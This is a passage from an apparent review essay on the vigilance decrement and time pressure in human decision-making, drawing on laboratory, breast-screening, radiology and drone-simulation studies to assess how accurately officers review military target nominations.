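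Jane Mackworth and Taylor found the opposite, also in 1963. Their participants watched for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand, and *d′* fell as the watch went on. It fell even when participants had to choose between alternatives, so a reluctance to report signals could not explain the drop. Jane Mackworth later found a partial explanation in an experiment with flashes, where sensitivity fell only when the flashes came quickly.

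In 1979, Parasuraman proposed a more exact rule. Sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory, which he called a *successive* task. In a *simultaneous* task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once. He tested the rule on four groups of listeners, who heard sounds at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which required memory, and others had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, which did not. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, as they would if everyone became stricter about what they reported. Only the group with fast sounds and a memory task lost sensitivity.

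A reviewer who compares a drone image with a remembered idea of a missile launcher has a successive task. Putting a reference photograph beside the image would make the task closer to a simultaneous one. If Parasuraman was right that memory is the critical difference between the two, this simple change would protect sensitivity during fast work. *The vigilance decrement* questions that explanation because the signals and non-signals in his loudness task were also much more alike, and listeners may have grown used to the sound.

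In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with a mean loss of 0.73 and a median of 0.55 on a standardised scale. They concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than Parasuraman's rule implied. The effect of event rate depended on the task. In successive tasks with simple sights or sounds, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

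Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When people become stricter, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so the calculated sensitivity drops. Suppose a watcher has a true *d′* of 4 and *c* rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Hits fall from 93 to 84 per cent and false alarms from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. With only 100 non-signals in each period, the experimenter will probably record no false alarms in either. Because *z* of zero is minus infinity, a common fix is to enter half a false alarm, or 0.5 per cent, for both periods. The calculated *d′* then drops from about 4.1 to 3.6, even though the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

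To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues ran a 12-minute online task in which people had to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers added the names of other animals as lures, to produce more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted all the words, but not when they counted only the targets and lures, though people still became stricter about when to respond.

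Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that adding lures to the ordinary words and targets produced three bell curves instead of two, so a model with one *d′* and one *c* no longer described the task. They also objected that the online test did not control where participants were or what else they were doing, and that scarce false alarms distort the measurement of the criterion as well as of *d′*. They accepted that people become stricter but maintained that sensitivity falls too. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated the experiment and found that Thomson's result held with the corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones.

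McCarley and Yamani avoided much of this difficulty in 2021 by varying the strength of the signals. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength gives an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that a stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, while poorer sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in the watch and found evidence of all three changes.

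Later studies have mostly confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), found decisive evidence of lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only very weak evidence that sensitivity fell. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in a preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes the largest of these tests, in which 356 people judged the gap between two small marks 40 times a minute against a flickering background. The researchers chose these conditions to provoke a loss of sensitivity but found decisive evidence against one. They also traced an apparent loss in an earlier study to a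 fault in its statistical model.

In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, presented in May, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that is closer to target review, because participants had to give a verdict on every item. They judged whether each image in a stream had stayed on screen for a short or a long time, and one in ten stayed for a long time. As the task went on, participants answered "long" less often, both correctly and incorrectly. Their criterion rose, and *d′* did not measurably change. They also left more images unanswered, but this did not drive the shift.

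The evidence now favours a stricter criterion as the main cause of the decline in detection: over time, people need stronger evidence before they report a target. Lapses of attention add to the decline. It is too early to rule out a loss of sensitivity, meaning a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets, in long, fast work with a heavy memory load. Several of the newer studies come from one small group of researchers, and modern vigilance tasks are often far shorter than Mackworth's two hours, let alone a military shift.

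### Why people might decline

*Resource depletion* theory holds that people detect less as a watch goes on because the effort uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. Psychologists used to think the decline happened because the work demanded too little, but Grier et al. (2003) point to newer studies in which people rated it as a heavy mental burden. Fraulini and colleagues cite measurements in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more when the task relied on memory. That fits the theory, although blood flow might also slow in someone who had stopped trying.

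If depletion is the cause, rest should restore performance, and feedback should do little because knowing one's score does not replace lost capacity. Switching tasks should help only if the new task draws on a different capacity, so an analyst who moved from checking images to checking maps might get little relief.

Other psychologists think the capacity stays the same but attention drifts to other thoughts, either because people lose control of it or because they decide the task isn't worth the effort. If so, a brief interruption or a change of work should help even without real rest, and feedback should help by drawing attention back to the task. Jenkins's 30-second interruptions and the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment fit this explanation well. But Fraulini and colleagues note that keeping people busy with continual responses has not prevented the decline, so making reviewers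 click more often probably won't prevent it either.

A third theory is that people report fewer signals as they learn how rare signals are. Participants often practise on a batch with many signals and then face a long session with few. In the number-judging experiment by Gyles and colleagues, signals made up half of the practice items but only a fifth of those in the main task. After reanalysing 30 studies, Craig argued in 1978 that people start by reporting more signals than there are and then cut back until their reports match the true rate. In his account, they become stricter without getting tired. This is closely related to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of signals when they are rare.

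If expectation is the cause, rest and variety should do little unless they change how many signals people expect. Feedback showing that reviewers approved several wrong nominations should make them readier to object, but feedback showing that 98 of their last 100 nominations were valid might make them even more reluctant.

None of these theories explains all the results. Expectation alone does not easily explain complete recovery after a half-hour break. Depletion does not easily explain the improvement after the phone call, which gave people no rest. It also does not explain why false alarms usually fall along with hits, since a loss of sensitivity with the same criterion would make false alarms more common. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that each theory is partly right and that the mixture varies with the situation. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025)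 calls depletion the most popular account but at best a vague one.

### Why a high event rate makes the decline worse

People detect fewer signals and respond to them more slowly when they have to inspect more items per minute. This could be partly because adding harmless items makes each item less likely to be a signal. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments, including Parasuraman's, that kept the proportion of signals the same, and people still performed worse at the faster rate.

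One likely reason is that a slow, regular task allows short rests. When five evenly spaced items appear each minute, a watcher can relax for most of the 12 seconds between them, but at 30 a minute the gap is only two seconds. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing unpredictable, people had to watch continuously and performed worse. Fast repetition may also dull the brain's response to each item. In a graph Jerison published in 1970, detection and electrical responses in the brain were both weaker at shorter intervals, although the two sets of data came from different experiments, one with sights and the other with sounds.

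The rates in these experiments are much higher than those in target approval. The predictions in the 1995 meta-analysis cover rates of 5 to 60 items a minute. The Israeli officer's 20 seconds per name is three names a minute, and the American officer's 80 sign-offs an hour is fewer than one and a half a minute. Analysts who watch raw video or a stream of software detections may work as fast as the laboratory subjects, but the person who approves nominations usually does not. For that person, the laboratory results suggest that a stricter criterion is a bigger danger than lost sensitivity. This is only a rough guide, because one nomination may require a dozen separate checks and nobody has established whether each check should count as an item.

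A backlog could also do harm because another case is always waiting, whereas a reviewer can rest between nominations that arrive one at a time. A queue limit would restore those pauses only if the reviewer were allowed to stop when the queue was empty.

Detection can also be expected to decline less in target review than on Mackworth's clock. The clock's double jump was over in a moment, whereas an image of a suspected launcher stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays visible. This helps only if the reviewer opens the image and looks at it.

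Judging a case also takes more thought than noticing a jump, and experiments with complex tasks have given mixed results. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline in detection among people who monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours, though these people missed many signals throughout. Jerison found that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal onward. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to act as cybersecurity officers and judge every 1.5 seconds whether the average of four noisy readings was too high. Over 12 minutes, lapses rose from about 5 to 7 per cent of trials, but people also got better at estimating the average, and the share of signals they caught barely changed.

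### Different causes, different remedies

If reviewers have become too strict about what counts as an error, neither rest nor a minimum review time directly addresses the problem, because a reviewer who notices that the "launcher" has no visible missile and approves it anyway has already seen the evidence. Commanders would have to change how much doubt justifies a rejection, stop penalising reviewers for rejecting valid targets and tell them about errors they missed. In the worked example, lowering the criterion from 0.75 back to 0.25 would stop 15 more of the 100 wrong nominations but also reject about 40 more of the 900 valid ones.

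A reviewer who has lost sensitivity, the ability to tell valid targets from mistaken ones, needs better evidence or an easier comparison, such as a sharper image or a reference photograph, and perhaps a slower pace and a shorter watch. Ordering the reviewer to object more readily would be a poor substitute, because it would also lead to more objections to valid targets.

Short breaks and interruptions are the most promising remedies for lapses, and software design can also help. On Mackworth's clock, a participant who did nothing missed the signal. A target-approval program can instead keep a nomination unapproved until someone acts, which would turn some lapses into delays. This would not stop a reviewer from pressing "approve" out of habit, so a second person who has not been on the same long watch would still be useful.

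An armed force could find out which problem it has by mixing test nominations with known answers into the queue, some blatantly wrong and others subtly wrong, and recording both missed errors and rejections of valid targets. A reviewer who starts to approve blatant errors late in a shift is probably lapsing. If the reviewer still catches those but misses more of the subtle ones and rejects fewer valid targets, the criterion has probably risen. If the reviewer misses more errors and also rejects more valid targets, that would suggest a loss of sensitivity.

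## Does the same decline appear in real inspection and military work?

Most vigilance experiments put students in front of a dull, artificial display, where a missed signal harms nobody. Critics have long objected that these experiments are a poor guide to how trained people perform in real jobs. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes two versions of this objection. Mackie noted in 1987 that people who monitor equipment for a living often get breaks. Hancock argued in 2013 that the laboratory displays produce the decline, because they bore people and take away their control over the work. Joel Warm and colleagues disagreed, arguing that automation increasingly leaves people watching instead of acting, which makes a decline more likely however good the display is.

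In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies in a medical database on the vigilance decrement, but only four took place in real working conditions. Two were about radar, one was about airport baggage and one was about breast screening in Norway. A wartime report found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of looking for submarines and after 45 minutes of looking for aircraft, but it gave few details and did not state how many operators took part. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic displays and found no decline among 16 operators.

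### Two readers, opposite orders

The largest field test comes from breast screening in England, where two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Both readers normally work through a batch of women in the same order, so if they become less alert as the batch goes on, they will both be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy in a trial called CO-OPS. The second reader went through the batch in reverse, so that a woman near the end of one reader's list was near the start of the other's.

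The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly decided whether both readers would see it in the same order or in opposite orders. The researchers had estimated from earlier records that opposite orders might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

The study found no benefit from having the two readers work in opposite orders. They detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women (5,272 of 596,642) when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 per cent (5,212 of 597,505) when they worked in the same order. If each reader had been catching cancers that the other was too tired to see, the two should have disagreed more often when they worked in opposite orders. But they disagreed on 3.4 per cent of women in the opposite-order group and 3.5 per cent in the same-order group.

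The individual decisions may explain this. Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case of a batch as in the first, so reversing the order had no decline to offset. But they became less willing to recall women for further tests. The share they recalled fell from 6.4 per cent at the first case to 4.6 per cent at the fortieth, which meant fewer false alarms with no clear loss in cancers found. In target approval, recalling a woman corresponds to rejecting a nomination, and missing a cancer corresponds to approving a wrong one.

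The trial had some weaknesses. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems hid it. Readers did not follow the planned procedure for 13 per cent of women in the opposite-order group. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the trial could not rule out a decline in longer sessions.

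### Up to 200 cases without a break

The 2024 analysis used the same data to follow readers through longer sessions. Many had read several batches in a row, so the researchers treated consecutive batches as one session unless the reader had paused for at least 20 minutes between them. They also added cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. Among 1,069,566 women, screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 appeared later.

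The share of cancers that readers found did not measurably change over 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours, but their recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent. *d′* stayed about level while the criterion rose, as in most of the newer laboratory experiments. A short break only partly reversed the fall in recall rate. Readers recalled about 4.7 per cent of women at the start of a session after a break of 20 minutes or more, and about 5 per cent after at least eight hours away.

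In the Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, cancer detections fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases of a session, while false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The fall in detections is close to the English estimate, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat the Norwegian result as partly in conflict with their own. Their English analysis estimated how the odds of detecting a cancer changed with every five extra cases. Compounded over 100 cases, its best estimate is a fall of about 4 per cent, within a range from an 11 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise, so the English study could easily have missed a loss as small as Norway's. Fatigue may not explain the Norwegian fall in detections, since radiologists there may have set difficult cases aside for later.

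A shift that is harmless in screening could be dangerous in target approval. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall women on such slight evidence that requiring more of it mostly spares healthy women an unnecessary test. A reviewer who already approves almost everything would miss many more wrong nominations after the same shift. Suppose two reviewers both have a *d′* of 2.5, as in the earlier example, and each raises the criterion, *c*, by half a unit. The one who starts at −0.75, rejecting anything doubtful, goes from catching 98 per cent of wrong nominations to 93 per cent. The one who starts at 0.75, approving more readily, goes from 69 per cent to 50 per cent.

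The screening results are good evidence that experts can keep up their catch rate for a couple of hours when they control the pace. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader records a decision, so the reader can take longer over it or rest. This partly supports Hancock's objection. However, every reader in the trial was an expert who set their own pace, so we can't tell whether expertise or control of the pace kept their catch rate up. A commander who gives experts a fixed 20 seconds per case should not expect the same result.

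### Software that recommends a strike

Wohleber reports the experiment closest to target approval, in which 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the most relevant task, software marked tanks in a photograph with red boxes and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun length. Students had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule each of 60 recommendations. They also had an easier task of counting symbols and several minor chores. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 87 per cent for the other.

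With the less reliable software, accuracy on the strike decisions held roughly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the better software it dipped less, mostly between 60 and 90 minutes. Accuracy at counting symbols was unsteady in the first hour but showed little lasting decline. Strike accuracy fell later than performance on Mackworth's clock. The students could see the drones nearing the end of their routes, and the late recovery suggests that they tried harder because they knew they were nearly finished. Like the improvement after Mackworth's telephone call, the recovery is hard to explain by depletion alone.

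Students agreed with the software's strike recommendations less often as time passed, especially when the software was unreliable, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. By the end, students were overruling it more often than its accuracy justified. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice had become an extra task, which students dropped to save effort. This counts against the idea that long hours alone make reviewers approve whatever the software recommends. It doesn't show that students caught more errors, because the accuracy score counts wrongly approved and wrongly refused strikes together.

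Students also let more images expire unexamined after the first 45 minutes. In target approval, this would be safe if the software dropped expired nominations, but dangerous if it approved them automatically.

Having something to do may help prevent the decline. Wohleber describes a 32-minute drone simulation by Gunn and colleagues in which people missed more threat warnings as time went on. The decline disappeared in a follow-up where people could use the mouse to destroy threats they spotted. Too much to do causes other problems. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding version of the four-drone simulation and found that overload made people less accurate, led them to neglect more images and discouraged them from using the software's help.

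*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier decline among soldiers in a U.S. Army drone simulator experiment. Twenty-two soldiers, not specifically drone operators, watched a map for four hours with a 15-minute break in the middle. They pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. These events came at 4 a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two. At the slower rate, which is close to the Israeli officer's three names a minute, accuracy fell from 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes to 88 per cent in the next 15 and about 80 per cent after that. At the faster rate, it stayed near 91 per cent.

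Laboratory studies usually find the reverse, that the decline is worse when events come faster. Kelley and colleagues attribute the loss to boredom from having too little to do. The evidence for a difference between the two rates is weak, because a statistical test of both together found nothing significant, and on a second day accuracy also fell at the faster rate. The team tried a blue-green light and an extra tracking task as remedies, but pandemic delays left only five to ten soldiers in each group, too few to show whether either worked.

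### Hours with almost nothing to do

Some military watches involve much less work than that. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied people who supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Hart tested 39 people in groups of three and got usable data from 30, of whom 43 per cent had military experience. They had four vehicles each and four hidden targets to find, and they could use the internet, eat, read or chat. Cameras recorded what they were paying attention to.

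Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and their attention to the screen declined over the four hours, but their reaction times generally got shorter. The second-best performer scored only 1 per cent below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. This participant regularly switched between the screen and other activities, and looked back often enough to help the software when needed. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

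People also made work for themselves. Hart expected utilisation, the share of time spent on tasks, to be about 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how often the software prompted them for a decision. Actual utilisation averaged 11 per cent and did not differ reliably between the groups. Reviewers with an empty queue may likewise reopen old cases or look for new ones, which could be useful or just tire them.

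A follow-up by the same laboratory shows how much the choice of participants matters. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students complete two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that reminded them to look at the screen. The chimes had no measurable benefit overall. The students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Hart's experiment, so most had little need of reminders, and some found them confusing. The students also scored low on a test of proneness to boredom and received $200 a session, whereas Hart paid $125. The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, but one person is too few to tell.

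Occasional glances are enough when a vehicle waits for instructions and an alert stays on the screen, but an analyst who only glances occasionally at live video could miss a man who is visible at a door for three seconds.

### Long shifts, nights and lost sleep

None of these experiments tested people who were already exhausted. The best figures on fatigue from long hours come from radiology, because hospitals often have a second doctor check the first doctor's report on a scan. Serious differences between the reports, known as major discrepancies, are a rough measure of error, although both doctors can miss the same thing.

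The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 scans read by ten trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies was 2 per cent in the last two hours of their shifts and 1 per cent earlier. *Errors in Radiology* (2024) adds that 29 per cent of all the errors occurred in those two hours, which made up 17 per cent of a 12-hour night shift.

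Fully trained radiologists show a similar pattern. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations and found that major discrepancies were more common on longer shifts, later in a shift and when radiologists read more scans. The last result could be due to haste as well as fatigue. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

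Night work seems to add a little more risk. In the same review, the major discrepancy rate for MRI and blood vessel scans was 0.15 per cent by day, 0.20 in the evening and 0.23 overnight. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the rate rose only from 0.13 per cent by day to 0.14 overnight. Health Imaging's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* describes the same pattern in 5.9 million examinations, which may be the same data. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) describes a Mayo Clinic study in which errors on body CT scans were more common in the evening and at night, even among fully trained radiologists.

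Night shifts do not always produce more errors, however. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes a hospital emergency department where senior doctors corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day. Radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 afterwards. The study can't separate the effect of the slower pace from that of the rest, but it suggests managers can prevent much of the harm from night work.

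Fatigue can also push the criterion the other way. The Hospitalist reports that less experienced radiologists recalled more healthy women later in the day when using a layered form of mammography. The researchers thought these radiologists knew they were tired and compensated by recalling anything doubtful. A tired target reviewer could do the same only if superiors accepted the extra rejections. The Israeli officers who described superiors shouting for more targets probably had less freedom to be cautious.

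For drone crews, the evidence comes more from complaints and accident records than from measurements of accuracy. Wohleber reports that crews commonly say long missions leave them tired and unable to concentrate. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described 12 hours of watching one house, "trying to stay awake until someone walks out". Kelley and colleagues cite an investigation of more than 400 American military drone accidents and mishaps that listed inattention among the main causes. Those failures mostly concern flying, and a crew could fly safely but still misidentify a truck. The Army team also noted that schedules often allow eight-hour shifts, although few studies had established when operators' performance in the field begins to fall.

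Intelligence analysts on rotating shifts are more like night radiologists, since both interpret images at hours when they would normally sleep. But a study of night shifts mixes the effects of time awake, time of day and time at work, so it cannot show how much of the harm comes from lost sleep. The Army experiment avoided this problem by requiring soldiers to sleep at least six hours the night before.

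Sleep loss makes lapses of attention more common. In simple reaction tests, sleep-deprived people still respond normally much of the time, but sometimes respond very late or not at all. A few good decisions are therefore poor evidence that a tired reviewer is fit to continue. If lack of sleep caused the fresh reviewer in the earlier example to approve a fifth of nominations without taking them in, the catch rate would fall from 84 to 67 per cent, and better images would not help with those nominations.

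### How close are these settings to target review?

| Setting | Pace | What people have to find | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target approval, as officers describe it | 20 seconds to two minutes per nomination | Wrong nominations, about 10% in one disputed internal check | Intelligence staff and officers |
| English breast screening (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Median of 36 seconds per woman, at the reader's own pace | Cancer, in about 1% of women | Specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year |
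| Simulated strike decisions (Wohleber) | At most 20 seconds, about one every two minutes | Wrong recommendations, 13% or 40% of the total | Students with about an hour's training |
| Army map watch (Kelley and colleagues) | 4 or 19 events a minute | Changed symbols and enemy symbols | Soldiers with ten minutes' training |
| Supervising several vehicles (Hart) | A required decision every 10 to 30 minutes | Four hidden targets in four hours | Adults aged 19 to 32, some with military experience |

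Breast screening and target approval can move at a similar pace. The median mammogram reading takes 36 seconds, less than the 45 seconds per target that the American officer reported with Maven. But a mammogram reader has four standard images taken to find cancer, while a target reviewer may have only an outdated record, as with the Minab school. Even if 36 seconds is enough to read a mammogram, a review that short may be reckless in targeting.

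The biggest difference between screening and target review is probably feedback. A screening reader's recalls lead to further tests, each month centres review the cancers that appeared between screenings, and readers compare their results with those of their peers. Readers therefore know how often they are wrong and whether they recall too many people or too few. Target reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, so nothing corrects their standards if they drift towards approving everything. The steady catch rate in screening may depend on this feedback, but no trial has tested this by removing it.

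Expertise also differs. Experienced photo interpreters may have as much practice as mammogram readers, but an officer who has taken an eight-hour software course does not. Stress is harder to compare. Screening readers know that a mistake can kill, but they don't work under fire or under orders to find more cancers by a deadline. In the simulated strike task, students who reported more distress were less accurate when the software was unreliable but tended to be more accurate when it was reliable, so the effect of combat stress is hard to predict.

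The drift towards a stricter criterion is the finding most likely to apply to people who approve nominations, since it appears both in the laboratory and among experts at work. The extra errors late in long shifts probably apply too, because radiologists make them despite their training and strong reasons to be careful. The steep decline Mackworth found in the first half hour is a poor guide for reviewers who set their own pace, but a better one for analysts who watch live video.

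None of the workplace studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted involved people approving military targets. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published what share of wrong nominations its reviewers catch, so nobody outside those forces can say whether reviewers catch fewer of them later in a shift, or how many fewer.

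## What happens to accuracy when each case gets less time?

The mammogram readers in England could take as long as they liked over a difficult case, but target reviewers often can't. Even a rested, alert reviewer can miss an error without enough time to find it. How much accuracy falls when a review is shortened depends on how long the review originally was and whether the available evidence could reveal the error at all.

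### How evidence builds up

Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with *evidence-accumulation* models. Suppose a reviewer is checking a truck that software has labelled a missile launcher. Each glance adds a little evidence: the load looks too thin for a missile, the cab looks military, the wheels look wrong for a launcher. Some of this evidence is misleading, so the running total fluctuates, but on average it moves towards the right answer. The reviewer rejects the nomination when the total reaches an upper threshold and approves it when the total reaches a lower one. Thresholds that are far apart make decisions slower but more accurate, because a few misleading glances aren't enough to reach the wrong one. Under a deadline, the reviewer must either bring the thresholds closer together or choose whichever answer the total favours when time runs out.

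The simplest version, in which the reviewer decides at the deadline, takes one line of mathematics. Let the evidence move towards the right answer by *v* per second on average, with random variation *s*. After *T* seconds it has moved *vT*, but its random spread has grown only to *s*√*T*, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Sensitivity is therefore

*d′* = 2(*v*/*s*)√*T*.

A reviewer needs four times as long to double *d′*. The table applies this to a reviewer who favours neither answer and has a *d′* of 1 after 20 seconds. That starting value is invented, so only the shape of the curve matters.

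| Review time | *d′* | Catch rate if the file can reveal every error | Catch rate if three errors in ten leave no trace in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.0 | 69% | 58% |
| 45 seconds | 1.5 | 77% | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 2.4 | 89% | 66% |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 | Over 99% | 70% |

If every error can be detected from the file, adding a minute to a 20-second review raises the catch rate from 69 to 84 per cent. The tenth minute adds only about 0.2 percentage points. In the last column, some wrong nominations look valid in everything the reviewer can see, as the Minab school apparently did to anyone who trusted its database entry. The reviewer rejects these only as often as valid nominations, so the overall catch rate never exceeds 70 per cent, however long the review lasts.

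The curve also depends on the kind of error. If the software has labelled a city bus as a launcher, *v* is high, and the reviewer may be certain within five seconds and gain nothing from the next minute. A good decoy has a low *v*, so extra time helps for longer. Once a reviewer has reached a threshold, extra time helps only if they keep looking.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) provides a rough test of the model. In the study, 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to find guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They saw each whole image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent with 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent with 5. Sensitivity was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5, close to the 1.99 that the square-root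 rule predicts when the time is halved. The close match is partly luck, since people usually answered before the limit.

The hurried group's extra errors were mostly missed weapons rather than false alarms. People in this group uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon, and they wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon. The rules encouraged this, because a late answer counted as "no threat". The hurried group also did worse when the weapon was outside its usual part of the image, while the group with 10 seconds did not. A hurried target reviewer may likewise check only where errors usually appear and approve the target if they find none there.

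### Radiologists at double speed

The best-known experiment with experts is a pilot study by Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015). They first measured how fast each of five fully trained radiologists normally reported CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10 per cent) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27 per cent) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

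The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the readings as independent puts the true increase between 3 and 30 percentage points. The radiologists knew they were hurrying, and did so for only 12 scans rather than a working week. The researchers also chose the scans to cover four levels of difficulty, which may not match an ordinary day's mix. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with more typical cases and longer periods of fast reading. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin objected more generally to drawing conclusions about the whole profession from studies with few readers and few scans.

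Larger studies use hospital records, where nobody controls the reading speed. In one, Hanna and colleagues linked busier shifts to more major discrepancies. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* puts radiologists' error rates at 2 to 6 per cent and notes that earlier studies also attributed errors to high shift volumes. But volume is an indirect measure of time per case, since a radiologist who reads 100 scans may have hurried, worked late or had easy cases.

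*Computed tomographic colonography* estimated the time radiologists took over 4,862 scans of the bowel. They spent an average of 30.5 minutes on a scan they judged normal. Radiologists who took longer found more polyps, but their detection rate was only 1 per cent higher for every 16 per cent of extra time, or about five minutes at the average pace. A gain this small is what one would expect if accuracy had already nearly levelled off at that pace. However, the comparison is between different radiologists, and the slower ones may have been more careful.

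*Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, which found that speed seemed to affect errors less than other human and technical factors did. Hospital records can hide the effect of haste because people slow down for hard cases, and hard cases produce more errors. In a study by Levy and colleagues, people who labelled clinical notes spent longer on items where software had given wrong advice and still got more of them wrong. The Sokolovskaya experiment is small, but it avoids this problem because the researchers set the speed.

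Working at double the normal speed therefore probably makes experts much less accurate, while adding time to an already leisurely review may improve accuracy only a little. None of this establishes how many seconds of review per target would be safe.

### Advice from software when time is short

Unlike target reviewers, the radiologists in Sokolovskaya's experiment did not start from a program's answer. In the accumulation model, a reviewer who trusts the program's label starts part of the way towards approval. If this head start is large enough to cut the catch rate at 20 seconds from 69 to 50 per cent, it cuts the rate at two minutes only from 89 to 85 per cent, because by then the reviewer has gathered enough evidence to outweigh it. The model therefore predicts that reviewers rely more on the software's label when they have less time.

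In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task, with more or less time and with help from a program that was either highly reliable or unreliable. People with less time followed the program more. As a result, they performed better overall when it was highly reliable and worse when it was unreliable.

That benefit does not carry over to target approval. In Rice's task, someone who followed a good program got most cases right, including those where it reported no target. A target reviewer sees only the cases the software has put forward, so a reviewer who relies on it completely catches none of its errors.

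*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) shows that overall accuracy can hide the harm done by hurrying. Its 316 participants used logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one about 20 per cent and a wrong one about 20 per cent. Half the participants saw a timer recommending 60 seconds per case, with no penalty for overrunning. Among those who saw the AI's answer from the start, the timer cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds and the score only from 77 to 74 per cent, but it raised the share of poor recommendations they followed from 41 to 59 per cent. Without any AI, the timer lowered scores from 66 to 51 per cent, so the advice helped hurried people on average, though they were worse at noticing when it was bad.

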